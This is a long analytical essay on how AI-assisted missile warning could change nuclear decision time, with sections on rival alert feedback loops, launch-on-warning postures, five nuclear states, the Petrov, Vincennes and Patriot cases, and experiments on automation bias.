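Two warning systems can also raise each other's estimates of the chance of an attack when no one has launched anything. Suppose country A detects an odd signal and sends its bomber crews to their aircraft as a precaution. Country B's satellites and listening posts pick up the activity, and its software raises the estimated chance of an attack, so B moves its mobile missiles out of their garages to protect them. A's software then counts the missile movement as evidence that the first signal was real.

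A simple model shows when this settles down. Suppose each country raises its alert by a fraction g of any rise it sees in the other's. If A starts by raising its alert one step, B responds with g steps, A adds g², and so on. A's total rise is:

1 + g² + g⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − g²)

If g is 0.5, A's alert rises by about 1.3 steps in all, so the reaction quickly dies out. If g is 0.9, it rises by more than five. If g is 1 or more, the alerts keep rising until somebody intervenes or both countries reach their highest level.

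Faster software would not necessarily increase g, but it would shorten each round. If people take an hour to assess the other side's latest move, five assessments take five hours, during which a leader might notice the pattern and make a phone call. If software takes five minutes per assessment, all five take 25 minutes.

The designers' priorities could also raise g. Software built mainly to avoid missing an attack would treat ambiguous movements as threatening. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, were concerned mainly with missed detections. Chinese warning software built with that priority would probably react more strongly to American precautions.

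Part of such a loop may have occurred in November 1983, during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated a war in Europe escalating to nuclear strikes. Burke writes that some Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack, and that Soviet nuclear and air forces in East Germany and Poland went on high alert. The loop would have continued if NATO had taken the Soviet alert as evidence of a coming attack and raised its own alert level. The exercise ended on 11 November and the danger passed. Able Archer shows how one side's activity can alarm the other, but because intelligence reports and human suspicion drove the Soviet reaction, it doesn't show how software would change the outcome.

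A false alarm during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis shows how a mistake can grow as it spreads between linked systems. A bear set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin it triggered the wrong alarm, which signalled that war had started. An officer recognised the mistake before the nuclear-armed interceptors took off. Everyone involved belonged to the same armed forces and could find out what had happened in Duluth. Two rival countries would find it much harder to trace an alarm to its source, and each would have reason to suspect the other's explanation.

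A conventional war could start the same process. Many satellites support both conventional military operations and nuclear warning. If one country attacked such a satellite to weaken its opponent's conventional forces, the opponent might interpret the loss as preparation for a nuclear strike. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that countries worried about threats to their nuclear forces may adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire. Either change would make the other side's warning system more likely to raise its estimate of the threat.

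Designers could weaken the loop by stopping the software from counting a rival's alert as new evidence of an attack when the rival was probably responding to an earlier alert by the software's own country. The software would need an accurate record of that country's recent military movements and an estimate of which ones the rival had seen. It could still get the order of events wrong. A rival that was preparing to attack would also raise its alert, and might wait for an exercise or a false alarm so that its preparations looked like a reaction.

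## When would a state keep the saved minutes for deliberation?

Even if no rival reacts, a government can use up the saved minutes itself. In the running example, software could give the leader 13 minutes to decide instead of 10. But planners write the procedures that connect the software to the leader, and they may use the extra three minutes for something other than deliberation.

Some of those uses do little harm. Planners could give officers a later deadline for their verdict, leaving time to check the software, or add another adviser to the conference. The leader would still have only 10 minutes, but would have better evidence or advice.

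Planners could also add nuclear options for the leader to consider. In Senate testimony published in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026), Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon under secretary, said the department was increasing the nuclear options available to the president. His wording doesn't suggest that faster warning prompted this. Still, if each new option took 20 seconds to explain, nine of them would use up all three minutes.

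Leaders would lose the most decision time if their state adopted launch on warning. Suppose a country plans to ride out any attack because its planners think a leader needs at least 12 minutes to decide on a launch before impact, and theirs would have only 10. Under this plan, the leader or a successor would have hours to decide after an attack. Software then raises the 10 minutes to 13, so launch on warning looks feasible and the planners adopt it. The leader now has to decide in 13 minutes what could previously have waited for hours. A leader could still refuse to launch, though the drills and checklists would create pressure to launch.

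### The comparison with seat belts

In a similar effect, which safety researchers call risk compensation, people who feel safer take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled out the lives the equipment saved. Many later studies found a smaller effect or none. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites related research on companies, which found that overconfident chief executives are more likely to pursue new technology and that overconfidence can lead to worse risks.

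The comparison explains why a safety improvement might encourage a more dangerous launch posture, but it is a poor guide to how often that would happen. Drivers speed to save time or because they enjoy it, while a government adopts launch on warning because it fears losing its missiles. It accepts a higher risk of a mistaken launch to reduce the risk of that loss, and may feel no safer than before.

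Drivers can also slow down when it starts to rain, but a leader in a crisis inherits a posture that planners chose years earlier. Drivers learn from their own near misses and from millions of other people's accidents, while nuclear planners have only a handful of false alarms to learn from.

A driver who wears a seat belt and speeds up a little loses part of the belt's benefit, but the country in the example lost far more than it had gained, since the software pushed it past a threshold. How close a country is to that threshold, and whether it wants to cross it, depends on what it fears would happen if it waited.

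### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. He explained why in a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*. If a state is sure that it can retaliate, "it doesn't matter how fast somebody is coming at you". A state without that assurance may worry that an opponent using AI, even one with only conventional weapons, could kill its leaders before they gave an order. It then has a reason to launch on warning or to pre-delegate, authorising commanders in advance to fire without a new order.

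Horowitz's claim is about dangerous uses of AI, and he doesn't work out how a state would use the saved minutes. But his reasoning suggests that a government loses little by giving its leader those minutes to deliberate if it trusts that enough of its forces would survive an attack, and that a government expecting to lose its forces will be tempted to use the time to launch.

AI could also weaken that trust by helping an attacker use drones and sensor networks to follow mobile missile launchers on land and submarines at sea. Horowitz doubts that this would make a disarming strike practical soon. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once, send the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Underwater, small uncrewed vehicles would have limited power and poor communications. However, the theory depends on what governments believe, so a government that wrongly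 thought its opponent could track its forces would hurry just as much as one that was right.

### Three stages of trust

Horowitz expects trust in AI to change as people gain experience with it. Early enthusiasm brings automation bias, in which people rely on software more than its accuracy justifies. They might treat a program that is right 80 percent of the time as if it were right 95 percent. Disappointment or accidents then lead to the trust gap, in which people rely on the software too little. Eventually users reach calibration, and their trust matches the software's performance.

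The table applies these stages to the running example. During the trust gap, officers wait for the software and then repeat the full five-minute assessment by hand. Once their trust is calibrated, they spend one minute checking the kinds of case the software tends to get wrong.

| Stage | Assessment (invented figures) | Minutes left to decide | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 2 minutes | 13 | Nobody catches the software's mistakes |
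| Trust gap | 7 minutes | 8 | Officers ignore a correct "no attack" |
| Calibration | 3 minutes | 12 | Errors that experience has not revealed |

The leader has the most time in the first stage, when the software's verdict is least trustworthy. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap in missile warning might help protect against automation bias. In this example, officers could spend three minutes checking the verdict and still leave the leader the same 10 minutes as without software.

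The order of the stages matters too, because a launch procedure can outlast the stage in which it was written. Planners might write a faster procedure while they overrate the software, and keep it after officers have learned its limits. A targeting review in the Carter years accepted launch under attack only as an interim measure, but the United States still has the option more than 45 years later.

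Countries may also never reach calibration for a mass attack, the case that matters most. In the interview, Horowitz replied that human officers also train on simulated attacks, and he thinks a missile launch is fairly well defined as something to teach software to recognise. That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes humans know better, but it means that officers and software could both be reliable on single test launches and wrong about what a mass attack looks like.

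### Weapons that a state must use or lose

One of the five principles in Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering a country's nuclear posture, which includes its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities. If a country got rid of its silo-based missiles, it would not need to launch them on warning, and the same software with the same error rate would be less dangerous. Lin does not say whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles.

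That debate continues for other reasons. In *Forced Into the Right Decision?*, Fetter (2026) returns to his 2019 article "A Cheaper Nuclear Sponge", which argued that building a new ICBM was unnecessary. The "sponge" is the idea that silos would soak up warheads an attacker might otherwise aim elsewhere. Silos can do that even if their missiles never launch, so a government is under pressure to hurry only if it also wants to use the missiles.

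Horowitz and Lin would usually agree about which countries have the most reason to rush. They differ over a country like the United States, which is sure it could retaliate but also has silos it does not want to lose. Its confidence in retaliation should make it patient, but the silos give it a reason to launch early.

### Five countries

**The United States** has been cautious about using AI in the final decision but is interested in using it for warning. People still interpret the data from its semi-automated warning systems, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar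 and other intelligence data. None of this shows what planners would do with any minutes saved. Horowitz's theory suggests that the president would keep many of them for deliberation, but the silos and the growing list of options are reasons to expect fewer.

**Russia** has shown more interest in automation. Horowitz's examples are Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack on the leadership, and Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that might wait off the American coast. He also says the limited information available suggests that Moscow is sceptical about letting machines decide to launch. Both systems fit the theory, since a country worried about its ability to retaliate would want them. But they do not take time away from a Russian leader, and if they work, they make it safer to wait. Insecurity can therefore lead a state to accept automation that gives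 its leader more time but might fire by mistake or be hard to recall.

China provides the strongest evidence that a government might use saved time to launch faster. Richter and Tom report that an official at a research academy of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Other Chinese writers are more cautious. One warned against automated retaliation in a 2021 article in the military's newspaper, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983.

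Experts differ on how carefully China would confirm an attack. Richter and Tom doubt that it requires two kinds of sensor to agree. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes the Pentagon's view that Chinese radars can probably corroborate a satellite alert, and thinks this would make the system work much like the American and Russian ones. Both views could be right, because a country can own both kinds of sensor without making its officers wait for both. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists also could not confirm from satellite images the Pentagon's belief that China had loaded more than 100 of its new silos.

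China doesn't fit Horowitz's argument well. Its ICBM bases had serious survivability problems before the build-up, according to the blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle (2024). Its arsenal has since grown to about 600 warheads, which should have made it more confident and patient, yet it has moved towards launching before impact. Horowitz could answer that Chinese leaders still fear an American first strike, which he says in the interview has worried both China and Russia for decades. Lin's principle explains the change more simply, since China has built hundreds of silos that an attacker can find.

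**Pakistan** appears in Horowitz's article only as a possible example of a vulnerable state that automation might tempt, and he offers no evidence that it is automating its warning. Its geography suggests that faster assessment might achieve little. Suppose, using invented figures, that a missile from a neighbour arrives in eight minutes, and that detection takes one minute, assessment three, the briefing half a minute and launching five. Even if the leader decided instantly, the launch would come a minute and a half too late. Cutting the assessment to one minute would leave the leader 30 seconds to decide. With so little time, a frightened government would probably find pre-delegation more practical than launch on warning.

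**North Korea** fits the theory most easily but has the least evidence about AI. Horowitz says he has no idea what its government thinks about the subject. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic nuclear strike if a hostile attack endangers the command system for those forces, which is the fear Horowitz describes. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch the strike, or show that North Korea could detect an attack early enough to have minutes to save.

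### Why did a secure state keep the option to launch early?

The United States had submarines at sea throughout the 1970s, which should have made launch under attack unnecessary, but it still added the option. It did so partly to save its silos and partly because planners wanted the missiles to hit targets on their lists. Fear for the command system also mattered, since a surviving submarine cannot retaliate without an order or earlier authority to fire. This counts against the broad idea that a state confident of retaliating will leave its leader time to think. It does not strictly contradict Horowitz, whose theory concerns AI, because the American option relied on human officers and a human president.

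Confidence did have some effect later. President Obama's 2013 guidance recognised that a disarming surprise attack had become much less likely since the Cold War. It therefore told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning but keep the ability to do it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama’s Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*.

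A secure state might also automate for reasons unrelated to survival. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, consider how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat can be more convincing if the leader seems unable to back down, and a government that automated for this reason would deliberately give up time to decide.

Most leaders probably wouldn't want to give up the saved minutes. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argues that leaders like to have the final say in a crisis and to keep a way out. This preference may be the best reason to expect a state to keep the minutes for deliberation, whatever forces it has. But planners and commanders write the launch procedures, so a leader who wants the time has to insist on it before a crisis begins.

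Horowitz thinks the type of government matters separately from the security of its weapons. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, so they may use AI to reduce the number of people between themselves and a launch. This would shorten the convening step in the time budget and could give the leader more minutes to decide, but with fewer people able to say that the warning was wrong.

We can't tell from the current nuclear states whether he is right, because the two explanations mostly apply to the same countries. Russia, China and North Korea are autocracies that have reason to fear a first strike, while the United States, Britain and France are democracies with submarines. China has joined the three democracies in endorsing human control over nuclear decisions, but a government could keep that promise and still launch on warning.

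If Podvig is right, the autocratic Soviet Union planned during the Cold War to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating, even though its leaders had less warning than the Americans. The democratic United States, which also had a secure submarine force, prepared to launch before the first explosion.

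## Did operators defer to machines in Petrov's bunker, on the Vincennes and in Patriot crews?

Launch procedures determine how long a leader can wait, but officers at consoles are the first to judge a machine's output. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a satellite warning that turned out to be false. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner that their radar had tracked correctly. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had misclassified as missiles.

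### Petrov's five minutes

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in the bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer for the Soviet early-warning satellites. His screen showed the launch of one American ICBM and then four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Within about five minutes, Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

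Most of the public account comes from interviews Petrov gave after the Soviet collapse, and the details vary. He said he had been taught to expect an all-out attack, so five missiles made no sense as the start of a war. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had gone on full duty only the year before. In some tellings, he found it suspicious that the warning had passed the computer's many checks so quickly. He was unsure, and later put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

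Some accounts add that the ground radars had detected nothing, but that was weak evidence after only five minutes. If Soviet radars could confirm an attack only about 15 minutes before impact, as Podvig calculated for Russia's later network, they could not yet have detected a missile with a 30-minute flight. Petrov therefore had to judge the alarm mainly by whether it made sense.

Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles can be written as a Bayesian update. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm had a 91 percent chance of being real. Suppose that one in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would look that small. The chance that the alarm is real then falls to about 17 percent. If one in ten real attacks would begin that way, the chance is about 67 percent. Petrov's argument therefore depended on his belief about how Americans would start a war,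 and Russian officers in 1995 took seriously the possibility that an attack would begin with a single missile.

If Petrov had reported the attack as real, his superiors would have had to decide whether to alert the General Staff and the political leadership. In Podvig's account of Soviet plans, the leaders might then have sent the preliminary command, which made a launch order possible, and waited for nuclear explosions that never came. The alarm would probably have ended within half an hour, although American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire. If Blair was right that Moscow relied on launching on warning, the leaders would have had little or no time to wait for radar data before deciding. Petrov prevented a dangerous alarm, but he alone prevented a nuclear war only if every later check would have failed.

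### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that used a long-range radar and computers to track many targets at once. About seven minutes after takeoff, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

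Aegis recorded the radar data and the buttons that many of the operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared these recordings with the crew's testimony.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in Aegis data (feet) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 | 900 | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
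| 9:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Reported a possible Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 9:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 9:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
| 9:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 9:54 | 12 | 12,370 | Fired |

The crew's mistake about the F-14 began when one operator's display briefly showed a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14s. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and Flight 655 sent only the code that air traffic control had assigned it. The operator had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the display kept showing replies from the area around the airport until someone moved its range setting by hand, and he didn't move it for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought the military code probably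 came from a military aircraft on the ground.

The Vincennes crew looked for an innocent explanation. A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight, which was 27 minutes late. According to Cox (2018) in *The Fog of War*, the dark room and a time-zone difference added to the confusion. At 9:51 an officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard.

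Rogers followed the aircraft mostly through spoken reports because he was directing the fight against the gunboats. The big screens in front of him could not show altitude as it changed, which appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles, including his chief air-threat adviser's. As the aircraft came within about 15 miles, a petty officer began announcing that it was descending, and was shouting by the end. The adviser passed this on without checking his own readout. He later told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

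Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought he really had less than a minute, once the aircraft had come within about ten miles. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Aegis radar's long range normally gives operators more time to gather data and think, but that it could not lengthen the captain's decision time so close to an airfield. Crowe blamed geography, but Rogers had partly chosen the ship's position. Cox describes him heading for the strait at full speed and entering Iranian waters after gunboats fired near the ship's helicopter.

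The captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited more than a minute longer. He used that time badly, though through no obvious fault of his own, because the most important new information he received was the false report that the aircraft was descending.

### Why did the crew report a descent?

One explanation involves the aircraft's track number in Aegis. The Vincennes first labeled the aircraft 4474, while the frigate USS Sides labeled it 4131. Aegis correctly merged the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship's data link used 4474 for a friendly military jet more than 100 miles away. Cox writes that when Rogers asked about 4474, he received an accurate report on the wrong aircraft, which was descending at about 450 knots.

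The recordings give this theory some support. At 9:52, one operator selected the distant jet for five seconds, when Aegis had its speed as 448 knots. Several of the crew remembered the threatening aircraft flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the airliner never exceeded about 385 before the missiles hit. The investigators ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had the number 4131 at the same time, but that does not rule out confusion over 4474, which had belonged to one aircraft and then to another. Still, a mix-up does not easily explain why several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigators matched that figure to the airliner as it fell, half a minute after the missiles struck.

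They also offered simpler explanations. The petty officer may have confused the altitude with the distance, which really was falling, or called out distances that others heard as altitudes. Navy medical experts added that stress may have led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, an effect they called "scenario fulfilment". The ship had been turning hard at 30 knots after one of its guns jammed, and books and equipment were falling off the desks.

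Ding's *Machine Failing* looks for the cause in a design decision made more than a decade earlier. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers objected that screen space was limited, operators already had too much information, the radar's beam might make the calculation unreliable, and the Navy had not asked for it. Without the indicator, operators in combat had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper.

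Ding traces such choices to "waterfall" development, in which engineers fix the requirements at the start and users test the system only near the end. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the requirements document in one meeting of a few hours. A government audit also found that Aegis crews could often guess the direction, timing and type of threat in tests. The audit was based on interviews from before the shootdown, so hindsight about Flight 655 could not have shaped them.

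Inattention under stress fits the evidence better than algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output when relying on it would be better. The best evidence for aversion is the adviser's remark about reacting to people, but he never looked at the altitude on his screen, so he did not choose the petty officer's report over it. The crew had also trusted another display when it gave them the military code. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended considering a clear "climbing" label on the big screens, which would have made the correct altitude trend much harder to miss. Ding explains why the ship lacked such a label, but not why an officer ignored the number directly in front of him.

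Correcting the reported altitude might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and not answering. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information.

Two crew members on the Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly identified the aircraft as a probable airliner and said they had told a senior officer, who did not remember hearing them. Cox writes that the captain, David Carlson, also thought it was civilian but said nothing because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture. The 1988 investigation records only that Carlson considered the aircraft no threat, partly because he doubted that an F-14 could attack a ship. If Cox's account is right, trust in Aegis did contribute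 to the shootdown, because it kept Carlson from speaking up even though he could not see what Aegis was showing or whether anyone was looking at it.

### One minute in a Patriot battery

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Early on 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq. The computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query to identify it and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

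The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found many causes. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, though it could have been limited to those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

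The crew had checked the computer's answer, but the check added little. The computer had already treated the lack of a transponder reply as a sign of a hostile missile, and the crew got no reply because of the same broken transponder. An independent source, such as a fuller picture of friendly flights, might have exposed the mistake. The ministry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so a short delay might also have helped. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

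Of the three cases, the Patriot shootdown is the clearest example of people deferring to a machine that was wrong. But the crew had reason to fear waiting, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed their radar and killed them. US Central Command concluded that they had followed their procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

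Commanders responded by ordering batteries to put their launchers on standby, so that an officer could check again before anything fired. This safeguard failed about ten days later, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

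The officer thought he had kept the decision, so he had not deferred to the machine in any ordinary sense. He either did not know or had forgotten that making the launchers ready would also fire them. In nuclear command, a rule that an official must approve each step would give little protection if that official misunderstood what the system would do next.

### Why did the Army trust Patriot so much?

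The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel thought this design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions.

With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate could be deadly. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 missions is about one in 20,000. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American batteries made only 11 engagements in the war, so the two aircraft made up 18 percent of them. The other nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles. More caution might have saved the three airmen but let one of those missiles through.

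Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where speed mattered and its designers could accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot used similar rules at lower altitudes, in skies crowded with friendly aircraft. The Army at first advised against using the mode, but Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made commanders more confident in it.

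Tests before the 2003 war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Hawley found that software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem and that the Army had not built the warning into its training. Crews practised set routines more than unfamiliar situations, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced people. A general who asked how to keep crews alert described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Officers in a missile-warning centre must also stay alert through long quiet periods, but none of them has ever seen a real attack.

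Ding again blames waterfall development, because users discovered Patriot's faults when changing the basic design had become slow and expensive. His account fits Patriot better than the Vincennes, since testers had documented the misclassification years before it led to any deaths. But the Army could have warned its crews about the fault without changing any software, so the way it bought Patriot cannot be the whole explanation. Hawley's account, which emphasizes training and staffing, explains the failure to warn them. The Defense Science Board was more cautious about causes in general and said the data were often too thin to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

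Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation traced the F/A-18 shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers readied. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The Army changed its training after 2003, and crews now practise cases like the two shootdowns and learn how to question the computer's classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that total training time had not grown much and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He also warned against trusting the computer too little, because people who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed by a large missile attack.

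### From a crew to a head of state

No simple rule about trusting machines would have worked in all three cases. Following the main computer would probably have saved Flight 655, but Petrov would have reported an attack and the Tornado would still have been lost. If crews had always waited for independent confirmation, the Tornado might have survived, but Patriot might have failed to stop some of the Iraqi missiles it hit. Famous accidents are also a poor guide to how often people defer to machines, which experiments can measure better.

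The effect of extra time also differed among the three cases. It would probably have helped the Patriot crew, because the Tornado was about to change course, and it would have helped Soviet leaders if it had been long enough for radar to disprove the satellite warning. On the Vincennes, the crew's information got worse during the extra minute. More time helps a leader only if better evidence can arrive before the decision and someone reports it correctly.

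Presidents would probably be slower than these crews to act on an alarm. Rogers and the Patriot operators thought a weapon might hit them within a minute or two, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. A president with submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate, and knows that a mistaken launch could kill millions of people. Petrov's job was to assess warnings and he did not control any missiles, so his case is better evidence about the officers who brief a leader than about the leader.

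In other ways a president may be worse placed than a crew. Petrov knew the satellite system well enough to doubt it, but a president may have practised with the warning system only a few times, if at all. Like Rogers, the president would depend on spoken reports and might never see the original data. An adviser with doubts might keep quiet, like Carlson, because they assumed someone closer to the machine knew better.

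## What do experiments show about people who receive machine advice?

Researchers usually measure how far people defer to a machine by asking them a question, showing them advice that is sometimes wrong, and seeing whether they change their answer. Someone who switches from a right answer to the machine's wrong one has shown automation bias. Keeping a wrong answer despite good advice may be a sign of algorithm aversion, but the person may also just have felt sure.

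*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind on a military task. In 2022, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft with some features hidden, and had either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

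In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and people could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI or a human analyst, whether they said it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it. When the adviser was an AI, people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16 percent among those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. If they are right, a leader who has had a few briefings on AI may be more likely to defer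 to it than one who has had none.

These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure bias directly. The results for people who did badly in the practice rounds are better evidence that knowledge helps. In that group, the share of changes that were correct rose with AI background, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

It is also unclear how much knowledge is "a little". The simple averages peak near the typical score, about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Horowitz and Kahn also fitted a statistical model that allows for age, education and other differences. In that model, a background score of b changes the tendency to switch by:

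1.289b − 1.547b²

The predicted rate of switching is highest when b is about 0.42. More than three-quarters of the participants scored lower than that, so for most people in the model, knowing more about AI went with switching more often. The 16 percent figure at the top of the scale appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score, which nobody achieved. Only 25 people answered both of the factual questions about AI correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

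### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured bias using only the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against a visual guide.

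| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted rate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates are about twice as high because they count only the trials in which the AI was wrong. The unadjusted rates also include the trials in which it was right, roughly half of the total, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. The adjustment also accounts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. Cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 12 percent, but that range is entirely below the civilians' 15 to 21 percent.

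The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. If half the advice was right, both groups "rejected" it about nine times out of ten, which seems far too often. The count seems to include people who did not switch because their first answer already agreed with the AI, since the totals match the number of all easier trials with AI advice. Such agreement would have been common among the cadets, who identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly without help.

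Kahn and colleagues conclude that people rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. This conclusion has little support because, as they acknowledge, they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their first answer. They also cite the USS Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion, although inattention under stress fits it better.

The difference in automation bias between cadets and civilians is more convincing, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful. The cadets were also more sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is on balance more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly tended to agree. But a person's AI background did not predict bias once the researchers controlled for whether that person was a cadet or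 a civilian, which counts against knowledge of AI as the explanation.

The cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft. The civilians got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser who seems competent, so some of what the study counts as bias may have been sensible. Practice scores did not explain the gap between the groups in the statistical analysis, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers from one American academy, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar.

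Kahn and colleagues also see good judgement in how the cadets responded to descriptions of the adviser. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told it was well tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still in training. The comparable civilians made almost no distinction. Trusting a tested system more is generally sensible, but in this experiment the "well-tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one, so the cadets were relying on the description alone. Missile-warning software could also have an impressive test record based mostly on simulated attacks.

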